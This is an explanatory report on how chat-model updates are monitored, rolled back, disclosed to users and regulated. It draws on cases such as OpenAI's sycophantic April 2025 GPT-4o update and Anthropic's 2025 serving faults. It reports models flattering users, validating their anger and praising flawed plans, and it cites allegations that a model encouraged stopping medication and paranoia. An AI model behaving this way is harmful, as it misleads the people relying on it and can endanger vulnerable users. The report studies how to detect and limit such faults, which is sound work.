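During a rollout, a team wants to check the results constantly so that it can stop early, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, demonstrated this by simulating Netflix's canary tests, which try new software on a small group of users. In 100 simulations with no real difference between the software versions, they applied two ordinary statistical tests at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per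 group. One test raised false alarms in 64 of the simulations and the other in 57.

The simplest correction is to choose the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each, as with a test suite that produces many scores. Lindon and colleagues instead used a sequential test, whose margins of error are wide enough to remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results. The test raised no false alarms in the same simulations.

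Their stopping rules also let a test end with a pass. The company stops the release once the results show the new version is worse. It proceeds once the results rule out a difference larger than it can tolerate, as with a guardrail metric. Until either happens, it keeps collecting data.

Sequential tests take longer to clear a harmless update. By their formulas, ruling out a difference of 2 percentage points could take about 330,000 observations per group, compared with about 88,000 for a test that analyzes the data only once. But they let Netflix find large faults much sooner. In two real cases, its sequential test detected slower video starts after 65 seconds and failed playbacks after 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

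Chat companies can't expect to detect flattery that fast, because a flattering answer doesn't produce an error message and someone has to grade it. The method is better suited to safety flags and complaints, which a company can count as they arrive. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for such counts.

Netflix's engineers also look beyond averages, because a few very long delays can drive people away even if the average delay stays the same. Similarly, an update to a chat model could lower the average rate of flattery while raising it for the few users who respond to flattery. To detect this, the company would have to compare the most flattered users in each group.

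Most of this advice comes from ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that researchers have given little formal attention to canary tests of models whose incoming data keep changing. Running the old and new versions at the same time, as Microsoft does in each ring, helps with the changing data.

### What to monitor

No single signal covers every kind of fault, and each one involves some access to private conversations.

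| Signal | Faults it can find | Faults it may miss | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of sampled conversations | Common ones, such as flattery | Rare ones | The users did not choose to share these conversations, so staff should normally see only scores |
| Safety flags | More prohibited content | Bad advice that breaks no content rule | Staff may need to read some flagged text to find false alarms |
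| Complaints sorted by theme | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Faults that users enjoy or don't notice | A complaint may not include the conversation, and the user may have shared only part of it |
| Signs of distress | Serious harm to a small group | Distress that people don't put into words | The results are sensitive health information, so the company should report only totals for each version |

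Sorting complaints by theme can reveal a problem that barely changes the total. If 200 of 10,000 daily complaints are about flattery and that number doubles, total complaints rise by only 2%. Looking at resumed Claude Code sessions separately would have helped for the same reason.

Public posts can also help engineers find faults. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, quotes a GPT-5.1 user whose tasks normally took a minute but were "coming back in ten seconds as pure nonsense". An engineer who read that would know to check the reasoning time. For GPT-5, reactions in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with the study's results for a longer period, so early posts were a fair guide to later opinion. But according to Xia and colleagues, people who dislike a change are more likely to comment on it, so complaints are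 a poor estimate of how common a fault is.

### One fault found in days, others in weeks

OpenAI withdrew the June 2025 update to o4-mini in less than a week, after its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The company could act before it fully understood the problem because the likely cause was a single recent change to one model, and the fault appeared in a metric it already tracked.

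OpenAI did not report how large the increase was or how many people had the update. The alarm may have been partly false, because if the update made answers longer, the filter had more text to flag. But withdrawing a version that is a few days old does little harm, so it makes sense to act on an uncertain alarm.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find three faults in the systems that run Claude. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not start investigating until late that month.

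| Cause | Effect | Known reach | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic began rolling out the fix |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
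| A bug in the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The wrong servers were ones that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to them. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, though the share of requests that did was much smaller. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The problem was much smaller on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

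Anthropic exposed the compiler bug in August 2025 when it removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a related fault. It believed it had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. After the removal, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally tries changes on small canary groups first, but its checks did not catch these faults. Its evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Several overlapping changes were producing a mixture of symptoms, and Anthropic had no clear way to match symptoms to changes, whereas OpenAI's count for o4-mini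 rose soon after a known update.

A company could match complaints to their causes more easily if it recorded which model version, system prompt and type of server produced each answer. It could then compare complaint rates between server types without reading any conversations. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating reports without sacrificing privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Complaints were again difficult to connect to their causes during the Claude Code faults of early 2026.

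Monitoring also has to continue after a fix. Anthropic wrote on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Its postmortem shows that it did not finish rolling out the routing fix on its own platform until 16 September.

### What a rollback needs

A company can only roll back to a version it has kept, so it should save the weights together with the system prompt, settings, routing and server software, and test that the whole set still works.

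Outsiders usually depend on the company for fixed versions to test. In March 2025 OpenAI told developers that it planned to put the latest GPT-4o improvements into a fixed, dated version. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the newest fixed version OpenAI offered was still the one from November 2024. Independent researchers can't test any later versions that OpenAI may have kept internally.

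A rollback also needs spare computing capacity. Suppose a company has 5% more servers than it needs. It can load the old version onto the spare servers, move 5% of users there, and reuse the servers those users left for the next 5%. If each round takes an hour, moving everyone takes 20 hours. With 20% spare, it takes five hours. (OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours.) If the company rolls back while only 1% of users have the new version, it has to move only that 1%.

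Memory and prompts can complicate a rollback even when the old version is ready to deploy. If the update changed the format of ChatGPT's stored memories, the old version may not read them correctly. The new model's system prompt may also not suit the old one. For example, an instruction that restrains a wordy model could make its predecessor too brief. The company should therefore restore the old prompt along with the old weights, and check how the old version continues conversations that the new one began.

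A stopgap system prompt can reduce the harm during the rollback, as it did in April 2025. Engineers write such a prompt in a hurry, so they should run at least a short set of paired test prompts before using it. They should remove it when the old version is restored.

Companies can also automate part of the response. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a system in which worsening health measures trigger alerts and automatic actions at each stage. For a chat model, an automatic pause seems safer than an automatic rollback, because it keeps the update from reaching more people while someone checks whether the alarm is false.

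A company can sometimes replace a model only in the conversations where it is most dangerous, as OpenAI did by routing sensitive conversations. In a September 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reposted, Nick Turley explained that the system routed each message separately and switched models only temporarily. This approach leaves most conversations unchanged, but it depends on the system detecting the risky ones. It also takes away the model a user chose, and Wu found that such switching became part of a wider protest over GPT-4o.

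### When withdrawing a model hurts people

That protest began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) called the immediate removal a big surprise. This was a planned replacement rather than a rollback, but it shows how people can react when they suddenly lose a model they rely on.

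Some users lost workflows they had built around GPT-4o, and others felt they had lost a companion. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* describes Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris who had been talking to ChatGPT about traumas from his youth when it changed without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports 10,000 upvotes for a Reddit post whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

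Within days, OpenAI said it would restore GPT-4o. Altman said it was a mistake to so suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. Platformer dates his promise to Sunday 10 August, while Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates the decision to restore the model for Plus and Team subscribers to 9 August.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o in the week or so after the launch. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 51.6% demanded these rights, though that group is too small to prove much. Lai concluded that the way a company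 makes a change can matter as much as the result.

We can't estimate from these figures how many of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users suffered, since all the posts came from 381 accounts whose owners had chosen to protest. But the figures suggest that giving people a choice, or at least some warning, would have reduced the anger.

The protest also complicates decisions about safety, because people can value a model highly even if it isn't good for them. OpenAI's clinicians later found that GPT-4o responded worse than an updated GPT-5 to people in distress. Restoring GPT-4o comforted some users and left others exposed to its weaknesses, and some people were probably in both groups.

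Platformer argued that users deserve at least several months to move to another model, except when there is a risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable for a planned retirement, but the exception is too narrow for a faulty update. A company shouldn't leave a model running for months if it encourages people to stop their medication, even if the harm falls well short of a catastrophe.

Finding a fault early also reduces the harm of withdrawing an update. The April update was live too briefly for many people to build a working method or a relationship around it. By contrast, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count, when GPT-5 replaced it.

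OpenAI gave more warning before removing models in 2026, but the amount varied. It announced 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, but only 15 for GPT-4o before its final removal in February. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were still trying to preserve GPT-4o themselves or persuade OpenAI to keep it.

Even when a company has to act immediately, it can tell users within ChatGPT that the model has changed, keep their conversations available, and let them take their notes and instructions to another version. Lai recommends planning such measures for when a model is retired. They are especially important for people who use the model for emotional support, because its tone could change suddenly while they are in a crisis.

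## Telling users, developers and regulators what changed

A rollback stops a faulty version from giving more bad answers, but people can't tell from it which of their earlier answers came from that version. On 29 April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update because of "overly agreeable responses", and linked to its longer explanations. Three months later, Georgetown Law still listed as an open question how OpenAI had informed the people who received those responses.

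### What a useful notice contains

A user reading a change notice needs to know how the answers differ, who gets the new version and when, what got worse in testing, and how to keep or return to the old version.

OpenAI has handled some of these points well. In its notice of 7 October 2026, it gave separate start dates for different plans and said the models behind Work and Codex would stay the same. When it removed the canvas editor from GPT-5.5 in May 2026, it told paid users they could keep using canvas in older models for a limited time. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it listed which newer model would continue each kind of existing conversation.

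An update can be hard to date because its rollout can take days. The GPT-5 entry in OpenAI's model notes has no date and describes the model as "slowly rolling out". A notice should give the first and last day of the rollout. Better still, ChatGPT could label each answer with the model version that produced it, so that users who later read about a fault could check their own conversations.

The table compares three of OpenAI's notices. The last column relies on accounts by Tom's Guide and Infobae.

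| | 12 August 2024 (GPT-4o) | 25 April 2025 (GPT-4o) | 29 October 2026 (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Not explained | Memory, science and math, plus "subtle changes" to responses | Shorter answers, less flattery |
| For whom | No plans named | No plans named | Free, Go and logged-out users, and paying users who reach their GPT-6 limit |
| When | One date | One date, though the rollout had begun the day before | One date |
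| Known drawbacks | None | None | None in the notice, but more factual errors in the system card addendum |
| Keeping the old version | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No option reported |

The August 2024 notice began with a joke, "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version and that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still "an ongoing area of research". This was candid and probably true at the time, but it meant that OpenAI was releasing a change it could not describe, mainly on the evidence that people liked it. The April 2025 update showed what can go wrong with this approach.

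The April 2025 notice was vaguest about the model's manner, which was what went wrong. By October 2026 OpenAI named the intended change in behavior and the people affected, but still left out the drawback. Infobae also reports that Mixed, a site that covers AI, criticized the notice for having no sample conversations. Most readers would have learned more from seeing an old and a new answer to the same question than from the phrase "more concise".

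OpenAI could have fixed the main omission with one sentence, such as "In our tests, this version made more factual errors than the one it replaces, so check important facts." If users couldn't return to the 7 October version, OpenAI should have stated that too. Tom's Guide suggests custom instructions for users who dislike ChatGPT's enthusiasm. Users who missed the longer answers could presumably ask for them in the same way, but instructions about style wouldn't restore the lost accuracy.

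Announcing everything has drawbacks. Few people read release notes, and if a company showed a pop-up for each of the 23 changes between January and October 2026, users would soon close them without reading. The company could instead show one line in the chat window the first time a user gets a version that behaves noticeably differently, and put smaller changes only in the log. Announcing an A/B test in advance could also bias its results. The company can avoid this by telling users that it runs such tests and publishing the details afterwards.

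### Fixed versions for developers

Developers who build products on a company's models use its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They can often choose between a dated version of a model, which should stay the same, and a general name, which the company can point at newer versions. Choosing the dated version is called pinning.

Calling a model by a general name is convenient for developers but risky. From August 2024, OpenAI's API offered the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. Willison (2025) warned that this name was "risky to build software against" because the model behind it tended to change without warning. When OpenAI updated the model in March 2025, he learned of it from a Twitter post, and the developer changelog didn't mention it.

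Pinning also helps outsiders distinguish a change in the model from a fault in their own test. A developer can send the same prompts every day to the general name and to a dated version. If only the answers from the general name change, the company has probably updated the model. If both change, the cause is more likely the test or the servers that both versions share.

But a pinned version lasts only until the company retires it, and it doesn't preserve ChatGPT itself, which adds its own system prompt, memory and routing. The accidental cut to Extended reasoning time in January 2026 was a change to ChatGPT's settings, so someone testing GPT-5.2 only through the API could easily have missed it. Timing the answers in ChatGPT would have been more likely to reveal it.

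### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the best-known early attempt to measure silent changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

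Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the score collapsed even though neither version was working out the answer. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. In their view, the original paper showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed but not that its abilities had declined.

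Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composite (non-prime) numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. This addresses part of the criticism but doesn't show a general loss of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right to separate behavior from ability, but a change in behavior can do damage by itself. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have found that software broken in June, no matter how good the code was.

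### Regression tests from outside

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied what developers should test when the model they use changes. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two datasets. One dataset had 1,000 online comments, and the other had 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

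The researchers treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave them 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these, and most of the drops exceeded 5%. The same update could also improve accuracy on one dataset and reduce it on the other. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the online comments by an average of 11.8% and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8%.

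These figures don't show how often a typical silent update does harm, because most of the 80 comparisons involved a switch that a developer would have had to make deliberately. The most relevant pair is the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, since a developer using the general name would have moved from one to the other without being told. Between those versions, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples.

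Accuracy is also a poor measure for that dataset, since only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labeled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models. The results were similar with F1, which takes more account of the rare toxic cases.

Their more useful finding is that 90% of the new errors on the GitHub data were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. An overall score hides new errors, because even when accuracy improved, at least one previously correct answer almost always became wrong. An alarm for every changed answer would go off too often, since about 11% of individual predictions went from right to wrong after an update. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing slices, which are groups of related cases, and raising an alarm when a slice's score changes by more than a set amount.

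For a chat model, one slice of the test data might be questions about stopping medication and another, business plans with a serious flaw. Testers should also record the exact prompt and model version, since the best prompt for one version may not be best for the next.

A single run of each prompt isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model takes the user's side 30% of the time on some question, two single answers will disagree with probability

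2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%,

even if nothing has changed. Not all changes are noise of this kind, however. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times to see how consistent the models were, and 63.8% of the new errors came where the model had given the same answer every time.

Outsiders can detect a large shift with a modest number of answers. If an update doubled the share of flattering answers from 20% to 40%, about 80 independent answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. A developer could run this test every day, with a false alarm about once every 20 days.

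### Testing whether two services give the same answers

A regression suite finds only the changes that its prompts reveal. A more general method is to test whether two services give the same answers with the same probabilities. The services could be one company's API this week and last week, or the same open model on two companies' servers.

One such test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar the answers are within each service with how similar they are across the two:

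D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are two independent answers from the first service, b and b′ are two from the second, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. If both services' answers follow the same distribution, answers from different services are, on average, as similar as answers from the same service, so D is zero.

For a simple case, let k be 1 if both answers open with a compliment or neither does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of the first service's answers open with a compliment, compared with 40% of the second's. Two answers then match 68% of the time within the first service, 52% within the second, and 56% across them. So

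D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

D is rarely exactly zero in a real sample, even when nothing has changed. The tester therefore pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and calculates D for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D as large as the real one, the services probably differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered models. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had released.

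*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, which makes frequent checks more practical. The method asks for only one token per request and records the probabilities that the API reports for possible tokens. Averaging these over repeated requests can reveal changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. The method works only where an API reports these probabilities, and many don't.

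Such tests can detect a change but not whether it made the model worse. Harmless and dangerous changes can both produce a clear result, and a very sensitive test will flag many harmless ones. A developer could run the lightweight test daily and the full regression suite only after an alarm.

They can also miss faults that affect few requests. A fault at Anthropic that began in August 2025 initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A sample of 1,000 answers would then have contained about eight from those servers, probably too few to notice.

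Most of these methods need an API. ChatGPT's ordinary users have different memories and settings, and some may be in an experiment, so two people's answers can differ for many reasons. OpenAI could give outside researchers test accounts with memory off, fixed settings and a visible version number.

### When an update triggers a legal duty

These methods would be less necessary if the law required companies to disclose changes in a model's behavior. The main laws on advanced AI require some disclosure when a model changes, but lawmakers wrote them to address far more serious harms than a chatbot flattering its users.

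California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

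The act mostly lets these large developers decide what "substantially modified" means. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it determines whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. A company could reasonably base its criteria on dangerous capabilities, in which case a change in a model's personality would rarely require one.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o came before the law. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4o, so the model might have fallen below the threshold anyway. Even if a similar update to a covered model counted as substantial, the company could publish every required item without mentioning flattery, because the act doesn't require disclosure of how the model behaves toward users.

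The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes this kind of harm too. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as helping make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Bad advice spread over millions of separate conversations isn't a single incident, even if the total harm is large. For similar reasons, the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, would probably not have applied in April 2025.

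New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it after signing to follow California's law closely. The act also focuses on catastrophic risk, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An update that made a model flatter users would fall outside it for much the same reasons.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation up to date, including the results of their testing, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold ten times lower than California's. Providers of such models must assess those risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. (Models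 already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the act. Under the code, a provider gives the AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for example because post-training has materially changed what the model can do. If the provider made the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the new version.

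Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, could conceivably include sycophancy. The code describes such manipulation as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A regulator could argue that a model that validated the doubts and anger of up to 500 million weekly users had this effect. OpenAI could reply that nobody had a strategy, and that a more flattering tone did not give the model a new capability. The company's reply seems to fit the code's wording better, but the question is still open, unlike in California.

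The EU's duty to report serious incidents covers death and serious harm to a person's health, not only catastrophes. But the provider has to establish or reasonably suspect a link between the model and the harm, which is very hard to do for one update. The report would also go to the AI Office, so users would still have to rely on the release notes.

### The attorneys general

In December 2025 dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They warned that failing to add safeguards might violate existing state laws. They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release and to publish timelines for detecting and responding to them. They also asked the companies to let independent auditors publish their findings without company approval, and to tell users directly if they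 had been exposed to harmful outputs.

The letter was a request and created no new duty, but it addressed the gap that Georgetown Law had identified after the April update. Its request about exposed users treats a faulty model somewhat like a data breach. OpenAI should know which accounts received HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, so it could have sent each one a short message giving the dates and suggesting that people reconsider any important advice they got on those days. Such a message might confuse or upset someone in the middle of a delusion, so a company would need clinicians to help write it, but that risk doesn't justify sending nothing.

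Ten months later, on 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but similar suits against OpenAI in their own state courts, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of paranoia.

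Arizona's suit is the most relevant to sycophancy. *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) reports that Attorney General Kris Mayes alleges deceptive practices and risks to minors. According to Tom's Guide, she accuses OpenAI of hiding features that made ChatGPT unusually sycophantic to keep people, including minors, on the platform as long as possible.

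The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing of advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). The states still have to prove their allegations.

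Consumer protection law could apply to an update like HH if the company misled people about its product, even if no one showed that the update was "substantial" or catastrophic. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, argues that OpenAI led the public to believe ChatGPT was safe and that people therefore trusted and relied on it more. Under that theory, a release note could be used as evidence, especially if the company knew about a drawback and listed only benefits.

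OpenAI would have a fairly good defense for its April 2025 note because its formal tests had not identified sycophancy, though the warnings from its Model Behavior team would weaken that defense. The October 2026 note might be harder to defend because OpenAI already had the test results. But it published those results in the system card addendum the same day, so a court would have to decide whether that was enough disclosure.

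Some states also have laws specifically for chatbots that act as companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and lets people injured by violations sue. New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. It is debatable how far these laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Neither requires a notice when the model changes. An update that broke a suicide protocol could put the operator in violation, but one that made the model praise bad business plans would not.

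Relying on deception claims alone could make notices worse, because listing a drawback creates a record that the company knew about it, while a promise of "improved style and quality" is hard for a court to test. A law could instead require companies to notify users whenever their own tests show a significant decline on certain measures. That rule would have forced OpenAI to mention the errors in its October 2026 notice. It would not have helped in April 2025 unless it also required a test for sycophancy, because OpenAI did not have one.

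## Fitting review into a weekly schedule

A company that ships a new version every week has little time to test each one before the next is ready. ChatGPT changed about that often only in early 2026, but a process that can keep up with weekly updates can also handle a slower pace. Some checks are quick enough to serve as release gates, which an update must pass before it goes to more users. Others take more than a week no matter how hard the staff work.

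### What fits in seven days

Many checks are slow only because they involve a lot of work. Within a week, a company can compare everything the model receives before and after a change, run thousands of paired prompts, simulate long conversations and hold blind comparisons. If these take too long, it can add computers or testers.

Other checks are slow because the effect takes time to appear. An A/B test should run for at least a full week, so it can't inform a decision that same week. Ibrahim and colleagues needed three weeks to observe people feeling increasingly understood by a flattering model. A company can't learn whether users regret following its model's advice until they have followed it.

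Extra time doesn't make up for poorly chosen tests. Several weeks of testing did not reveal that Anthropic's brevity instruction harmed Claude Code.

### A worked week

The timetable below is hypothetical. In it, a company retrains a chat model to give shorter answers, using familiar reward signals, so the update needs a standard review. Before Monday, the company decides how much worse each measure may get.

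| When | Step | Staff hours | Owner | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 to 12:00 | Freeze the weights, system prompt and settings, and compare all inputs with the production model's | 3 | Release engineer | Nobody can explain a difference |
| Monday 12:00 to Tuesday 09:00 | Run automated tests on the candidate, the production model and a fixed older version | 6 | Head of evaluation | A critical measure exceeds its limit, and does so again with new prompts |
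| Tuesday 09:00 to 13:00 | Blind comparison by ten expert testers | 40 | Head of model behavior | A tester reports grave harm |
| Tuesday 13:00 to Wednesday 13:00 | Test the testers' concerns and check a sample of the automated grades | 16 | Head of evaluation | The tests confirm a concern, or can't settle one that two testers share |
| Wednesday 13:00 to 14:00 | Decision | 4 | A named approver with no usage targets | A result is missing, or the head of model behavior vetoes the release |
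| Wednesday 14:00 to Monday 10:00 | Release to 1% of users | 10 | On-call engineer | Safety flags rise, or a guardrail metric exceeds its limit |
| From Monday 10:00 | Release to 10%, then 50%, then everyone | Not counted | On-call engineer | Any of the same signs appears in the larger groups |

The steps before the wider release take 79 staff hours, or about a working week for two people. Half of that time goes to the blind comparison, which lets each tester hold about 40 six-minute conversations.

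If an engineer edits the system prompt on Tuesday to fix a fault, the automated tests have to start again, so the update misses Wednesday's decision and waits until the following week. With a monthly schedule, the same edit would delay the update by a month, and the team would be more tempted to skip the retest.

The 1% stage lasts nearly five days because it also serves as a short experiment for an update that has had no A/B test. A randomly chosen group of the same size keeps the production model for comparison. The stage includes a weekend, and the update reaches larger groups on a Monday, when most staff are at work. OpenAI, by contrast, completed its April 2025 rollout on a Friday.

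The wider release takes another week, so each update takes two weeks and consecutive updates overlap. When the company freezes the next candidate, the current update has reached only 10% of users. The next candidate probably builds on the current update, so if the company has to withdraw that update, it must also rebuild and retest the candidate. It can limit the disruption by testing the candidate against both the current update and the version most users still have.

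### When a check takes three weeks

If an update makes the chat model warmer, the company needs a study of about three weeks to find out whether people come to depend on the model.

The company can hold the update for a slower release, perhaps once a month, alongside other changes that need long studies. This protects users from an untested effect but delays any benefit from the update. Because the slower release combines several risky changes, the company has to test them together as well as individually.

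Alternatively, a few people can use the new version while the study runs. The number needed depends on the question. Ibrahim and colleagues gave a flattering model to roughly a quarter of their 1,364 participants, which was enough to measure how people felt about it. Detecting a rare harm requires a much larger group, though possibly still less than 1% of ChatGPT's users.

The company will release three more weekly updates during the study. If neither group gets them, the comparison still isolates the effect of the added warmth, but the model tested will be three versions old by the end. If both groups get them, the company has to make each update twice, with and without the warmth. That is easy when the warmth comes from a line in the system prompt but takes much more work when it comes from training. For a trained change, it is probably better to leave both groups on their original versions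 and then run a short test on the current model.

The company should also set an end date for the trial, after which the few users return to the production model unless the results support the change. Without an end date, the trial can become a release that nobody decided on.

### Four arrangements

The next table compares four ways of organizing reviews for 52 updates a year. As before, a light review takes half a working day, a standard review takes three days, and a full review takes ten. One team has about 250 working days a year.

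| Arrangement | Review days a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every update | 520 | Long delays, including for repairs |
| Review scaled to risk | 151 | A harmful change can get too low a rating |
| Small changes with light review, plus a monthly full audit against a fixed version | 146 | A fault can stay live for weeks |
| Advance approval of a bounded range of changes | 180 | The approved tests may not measure what goes wrong |

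Fully reviewing every update would take more than two teams, and even with enough staff, each update would reach users at least two weeks after it was ready. The estimate for scaled review uses the same mix of light, standard and full reviews as the earlier example. The estimate for advance approval allows 20 days to prepare the plan, one day each for 40 updates within the approved range, and a full review for each of the 12 updates outside it.

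The monthly audit is good at finding slow drift. Zhou treats "instability under change" as a separate category of risk because updates can make a system worse after it has passed its tests. For example, a sycophancy audit against the January 2025 version of GPT-4o might have caught GG's flattery before HH was ready. But a fault that gets past the light review waits on average about 15 days for the next audit and another 14 for that audit to finish, and HH would have done its damage by then.

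When an audit finds a decline, the company also has to trace it to one of the month's updates. If it has kept all four weekly versions, it can find the update in which the fault appeared with two tests. It tests the second version, then the first if the fault is already there or the third if it isn't. If several changes interacted, though, that update may have caused the fault only in combination with earlier ones.

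Scaled review seems the best basis because it puts most of the effort into changes such as a new reward signal. It depends on ratings that can be wrong, so it also needs audits. Monthly audits would bring the total to 271 days, slightly more than a single team has available. Quarterly audits would bring it to 191, but drift could then go unnoticed for three months.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

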